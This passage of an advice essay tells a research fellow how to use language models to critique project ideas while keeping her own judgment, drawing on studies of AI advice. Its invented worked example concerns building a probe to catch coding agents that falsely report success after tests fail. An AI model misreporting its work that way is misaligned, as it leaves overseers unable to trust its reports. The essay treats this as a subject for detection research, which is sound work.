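5. Sort the criticisms without a model. Merge the duplicates, decide which are correct, and decide which of those would change the plan. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he gets better answers by giving one model the responses of several others to assess and combine. That is a good way to get an answer, but it leaves the fellow with no sorting to do, and sorting is where she practises most. A warning sign is that she has marked nearly everything important.

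6. Check the decisive criticisms against papers, code or a small experiment. Otherwise she is only choosing between her opinion and the model's. If she has changed her plan but can't name a fact she learned outside the chat, she has skipped this step.

7. Revise the idea and the forecast, and record what changed her mind. An entry such as "the model was right" is too vague to help her next time.

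### Does committing first help?

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), which randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university to three groups. One group judged each classroom case before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Participants chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and an expert panel had set the correct answers. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error. For example, one described a pupil as disengaged for rarely speaking in class, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

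When the advice was misleading, the teachers who judged first got 53.5% of cases right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the bad recommendation in full less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the advice was good, the two groups' scores were not significantly different (65.2% and 66.2%), though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first. Taken at face value, these differences mean that judging first improves overall accuracy if more than about one recommendation in 17 is misleading, and models picking between research proposals are wrong far more often than that.

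Committing to an answer first seems to matter less when the model is better than the person using it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult diagnoses with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine points. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group, so there was little bad advice to guard against.

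Time matters too. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use GPT-4o only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

| When people had the model | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
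|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The statistical evidence for the reversal between the two columns is strong, although none of the differences within the 30-minute column is significant on its own. With 30 minutes, people who got the model late made as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. This is close to what the fellow wants from a sparring partner. If she has to decide in ten minutes, she should ask the model straight away and not count the session as practice.

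Committing first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three interventions meant to make people think before accepting AI advice failed to reduce its influence. The interventions did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often find the most effective interventions of this kind frustrating. A fellow who writes "seems fine, 70%" just to finish the step probably gains nothing from it.

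Another reason to mark guesses as guesses during the session is that the fellow may no longer think she was unsure if she waits until afterward. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly reversed this.

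Most of these results concern decisions people made while they could see the advice. On learning, Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a model's explanations of maths problems helped students most on a later test when they had tried the problems first.

### Commit on paper, not in the chat

The fellow's notes should stay out of the first prompt. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who answered before the model did pasted their diagnoses in along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them, and 3% of the time when it didn't.

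In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made the models less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. Expert reasoning made them 20.4 points more likely to include it, partly because a model could repeat the right answer. In the three models tested, adding that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

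So the fellow should get the model's independent view before showing it her objections, and when she shows them, she should say that she is unsure of them. She then has two separate opinions to compare and can start arguing with the model.

### Models that ask instead of answer

A model can also ask questions and let the researcher find the problem herself. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in which people spotted flawed statements more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw.

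*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with three alternatives, using 85 students and recent graduates. One version had people explain the material back, one presented counterarguments and quizzes, and one gave hints. On a logic puzzle, people who got hints scored 45% higher than those with the plain chatbot, the only clear difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons. The counterargument version is the closest to sparring. Its users scored between those two groups, but on average they answered only about 0.8 of the 2.5 quizzes they saw per task. On the other task, users of the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3, the lowest score of the four groups.

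Guiding questions don't help much if the user can get answers without attempting them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 students on a university course in mathematical proof. Half of them, chosen at random, got early access to two tools: a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions, and a reviewer that commented only on proofs the student had already attempted. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points but produced no significant difference in the next exam, which students took without AI. In one exchange, a student answered the chatbot's questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and the chatbot supplied another step of the proof each time.

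Later, when all students had both tools, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about three points lower, even after the team adjusted for earlier grades and confidence. Use of the reviewer showed no such pattern. Students chose how much to use each tool, so struggling students may just have sent more messages.

A chatbot's question can also mislead. One student tried to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks by choosing two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each. This gives 84,480 hands, but the correct number is 103,776, because the method leaves out hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot asked about duplicates and then said the method counted some hands twice, which led the student away from the error when it was visible and the student was ready to learn from it. The chatbot ran on a 2024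 version of GPT-4o. Current models would probably get this right, but they could easily make the same kind of mistake about a research proposal.

*Critical Inker* (2026), a prototype that questions writers about the logic of their arguments, had a milder problem. It sometimes asked early users about things they felt they had already covered, though some said it made them think for themselves.

Feedback on how people are thinking may work better than questions about the subject. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), such feedback led people to leave fewer answers to the model and to score higher on a later test without it. Rewarding people for effort had no significant effect on either. The fellow could get a simple version by asking the model, at the end of a session, to comment on which decisions she made and which she left to it.

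None of this evidence comes from people choosing research projects, and its strength varies from step to step.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Commit first | Direct evidence that it helps people resist bad advice, with some exceptions; less evidence on later unaided work |
| Ask neutrally and withhold one's own view | Direct evidence that the answer is less biased |
| Compare in both orders | Direct evidence that order affects answers; using a rival idea is only sensible practice |
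| Use more than one model | Direct evidence that it finds more flaws, but none that it teaches more |
| Sort alone | Inferred from studies in which people who handed over the thinking learned less |
| Check outside the chat | Inferred from chess, Go and programming, where reliable feedback came with the task |
| Revise and record | Sensible practice |

### Sample prompts

For criticism:

> What are the five most serious problems with this research proposal? For each, quote the relevant passage and say what fact would show that the problem isn't real. If there are fewer than five, list only those.

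Asking for a fact that would settle each problem gives the fellow something to check. If she wants more practice and has time, she can add: "Before you describe each problem, ask me one question about it and wait for my answer."

For the other side:

> Make the best case that nobody should spend four months on this project. Then name the finding that would most weaken that case.

The model will produce this case no matter how good the project is, so the fellow should try to rebut the answer rather than accept it as a verdict.

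For a prediction:

> Here is an experiment plan, along with the results of earlier runs. What is the probability that the success rate rises by more than five points? Give the main reason, and say what we should see in the logs if that reason is right.

The last request lets her find out whether a correct forecast was right for the reason given.

For a draft:

> List the claims in this abstract. Next to each, quote the result that supports it, and say whether the claim goes further than the result. Don't give a score.

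### One session from start to finish

The details of this session are invented. The fellow's next idea is to detect when coding agents report success after a test has failed, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. She would train the probe on simple lies, by telling a model to answer geography questions falsely, and then test whether it also catches a coding agent's false reports. Her test set would contain 100 false reports and 100 honest ones.

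She writes in her notes that the project is worth doing and gives a 65% chance that the probe will flag at least 60 of the false reports and at most five of the honest ones. She also lists three objections. The probe might respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself. Two hundred reports might be too few. And agents might lie too rarely to supply 100 false reports.

She then asks a model to compare the probe with a rival project, a survey of what agents leave out of their reports. The model gives the probe a 70% chance of being the better project when the probe comes first and 45% when it comes second, so she ignores the comparison. Next, she asks two models, twice each, for the five most serious problems with the probe. She gets 16 criticisms, or 12 after removing repeats.

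Sorting the criticisms takes her 40 minutes. She quickly marks three as wrong or irrelevant. She marks five more as correct but minor, including the one about sample size. She hesitates over one of the three she rejected because both models raised it, citing a paper as proof that such probes fail on agents. She reads the paper and finds that it tested only chatbots, so she still rejects the criticism. The remaining four are correct and important.

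| Criticism | In her notes? | What she found when she checked |
|---|---|---|
| The probe may detect the instruction to lie | Yes | Every false answer in the training data follows that instruction, and no true answer does |
| The agent may believe its false reports | No | In 6 of 20 false reports, the agent had never opened the test results |
| The probe may detect failure, since most honest reports describe successes | No | A rough probe flagged 12 of 30 honest reports of failure |
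| A model that reads the agent's log may catch false reports without a probe | No | It caught 17 of 20 |

She rebuilds the test set entirely from failed tasks in which the agent had seen the failure. Half of the reports will admit the failure and half won't. She changes the question to whether the probe catches any of the false reports that the log reader misses, and lowers her estimate of the chance of reaching the original target to 30%. Under "what changed my mind", she writes that the third criticism had sounded far-fetched until she saw the 12 flags.

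Which of the four important problems she foresaw is more useful to look at than how many. She foresaw the one that concerned the training data. Two of the three she missed concerned the test data, where she had assumed that every false report was a lie and that honesty was the only difference between the two groups. For the next few weeks, she could practise on published papers by reading the description of the test set, then listing every difference there might be between the groups besides the intended one, before reading which controls the researchers ran. She missed the log reader for a different reason, which is that she hadn't asked what a simpler method could do. If she forgets to ask that again, she should practise it next.

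The one-in-four figure doesn't measure her skill, because the models supplied most of the list, she graded it herself, and it leaves out any serious problem that she and both models missed.

### Testing for real improvement

The fellow needs to test her judgment regularly without a model. Every month or two, she could choose between pairs of proposals she hasn't seen. She could then compare her choices with those experienced colleagues made separately or, if her mentor has old proposals on file, with how the projects turned out. Baig and colleagues share their benchmark and the researchers' ratings behind it with AI safety researchers on request, which would save her making an answer key.

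Unfortunately, such a test needs a lot of judgments. Suppose she wants to know whether she has improved from 60% to 77%, the scores of the best model and of experienced researchers on that benchmark. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't (a 5% significance level). The number of judgments she needs on each occasion is about

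*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With 0.60 and 0.77, this is 7.84 × 0.417 ÷ 0.0289, or about 113 judgments before and another 113 after. At ten minutes a proposal, the pace of the benchmark's raters, each round would take about 38 hours.

That is for a very large improvement. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, she would need nearly 1,500 judgments each time. If her answer key is a colleague who is right only 77% of the time, detecting a true rise from 60% to 77% would take about 440, because the colleague's mistakes make the measured rise smaller. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so if she did half now and half in six months, she would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 77%.

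She can't avoid this by scoring a few proposals and comparing them all with each other. Sixteen proposals make 120 pairs, but the formula assumes independent judgments, and one badly misjudged proposal would affect 15 of the pairs.

One person will therefore rarely be able to show that her taste has improved, but a fellowship could do better by pooling its fellows' judgments. If 40 fellows each judged a dozen pairs at both the start and the end of the programme, and in between half used this procedure and half used models as they liked, each group would supply 240 judgments each time. The analysis would have to allow for differences between fellows, so they would carry somewhat less information than 240 independent judgments.

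Meanwhile, she can track evidence that builds up faster, such as her forecasts of small experiments. She can also borrow two measures from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs. When she and the model disagree and the truth later comes out, she can record how often she switched to the model's answer when it was right and how often she kept her own when she was right. If the first number is low, she is too stubborn, and if the second is low, she gives in too easily. But both measure how well she uses advice, so she could improve them without getting better at judging alone.

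### When to ask a person

The researcher should take some questions to a colleague regardless of the model's answer, because much of the relevant information was never published. These include whether anyone would use the result, whether another team is already doing the work, and whether reviewers in the field would expect a particular control. She should also consult a colleague when a criticism would end the project and she can't check it herself, or when her reasons for liking the idea haven't changed after several sessions.

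The person needn't be senior. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people tend to write to the most prominent researcher they can think of, but that someone who joined a team in the past six months often has more time and can still give good advice. He recommends writing to a paper's first author rather than the well-known academic listed last, and says he is most likely to answer an email if he can do it within a minute. A session is good preparation for writing such an email, because the fellow can use it to narrow "what do you think of my project?" to "would the probe still be worth building if a log reader catches 85% of false reports?"

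### Beginners, experienced researchers and mentors

Beginners are the most likely to be misled by a model's confident mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

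A beginner should therefore start with old proposals whose outcomes someone knows, and act only on criticisms she can check. As long as she writes down her own choice first, she can still let a mentor, or even a model, choose her first project, since either may well choose better. If she has little time, she should keep the notes, the sorting and one check, and drop the comparison with a rival.

Experience protected the radiologists only partly, so experienced researchers should also commit to a judgment before seeing the model's, at least on large decisions. For a routine experiment, a forecast and one line of reasoning are enough. Experienced researchers are also more likely to dismiss a good criticism because it comes from a model, so they could keep a list of the important criticisms they rejected and reread it when the results are in.

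A mentor who sees only the finished proposal can't tell whose judgment went into it, so it would be better to ask for the fellow's first notes and her sorted list as well. The mentor can sort the same 12 criticisms before the meeting, without looking at her marks, and spend the meeting on the two or three where they disagree.
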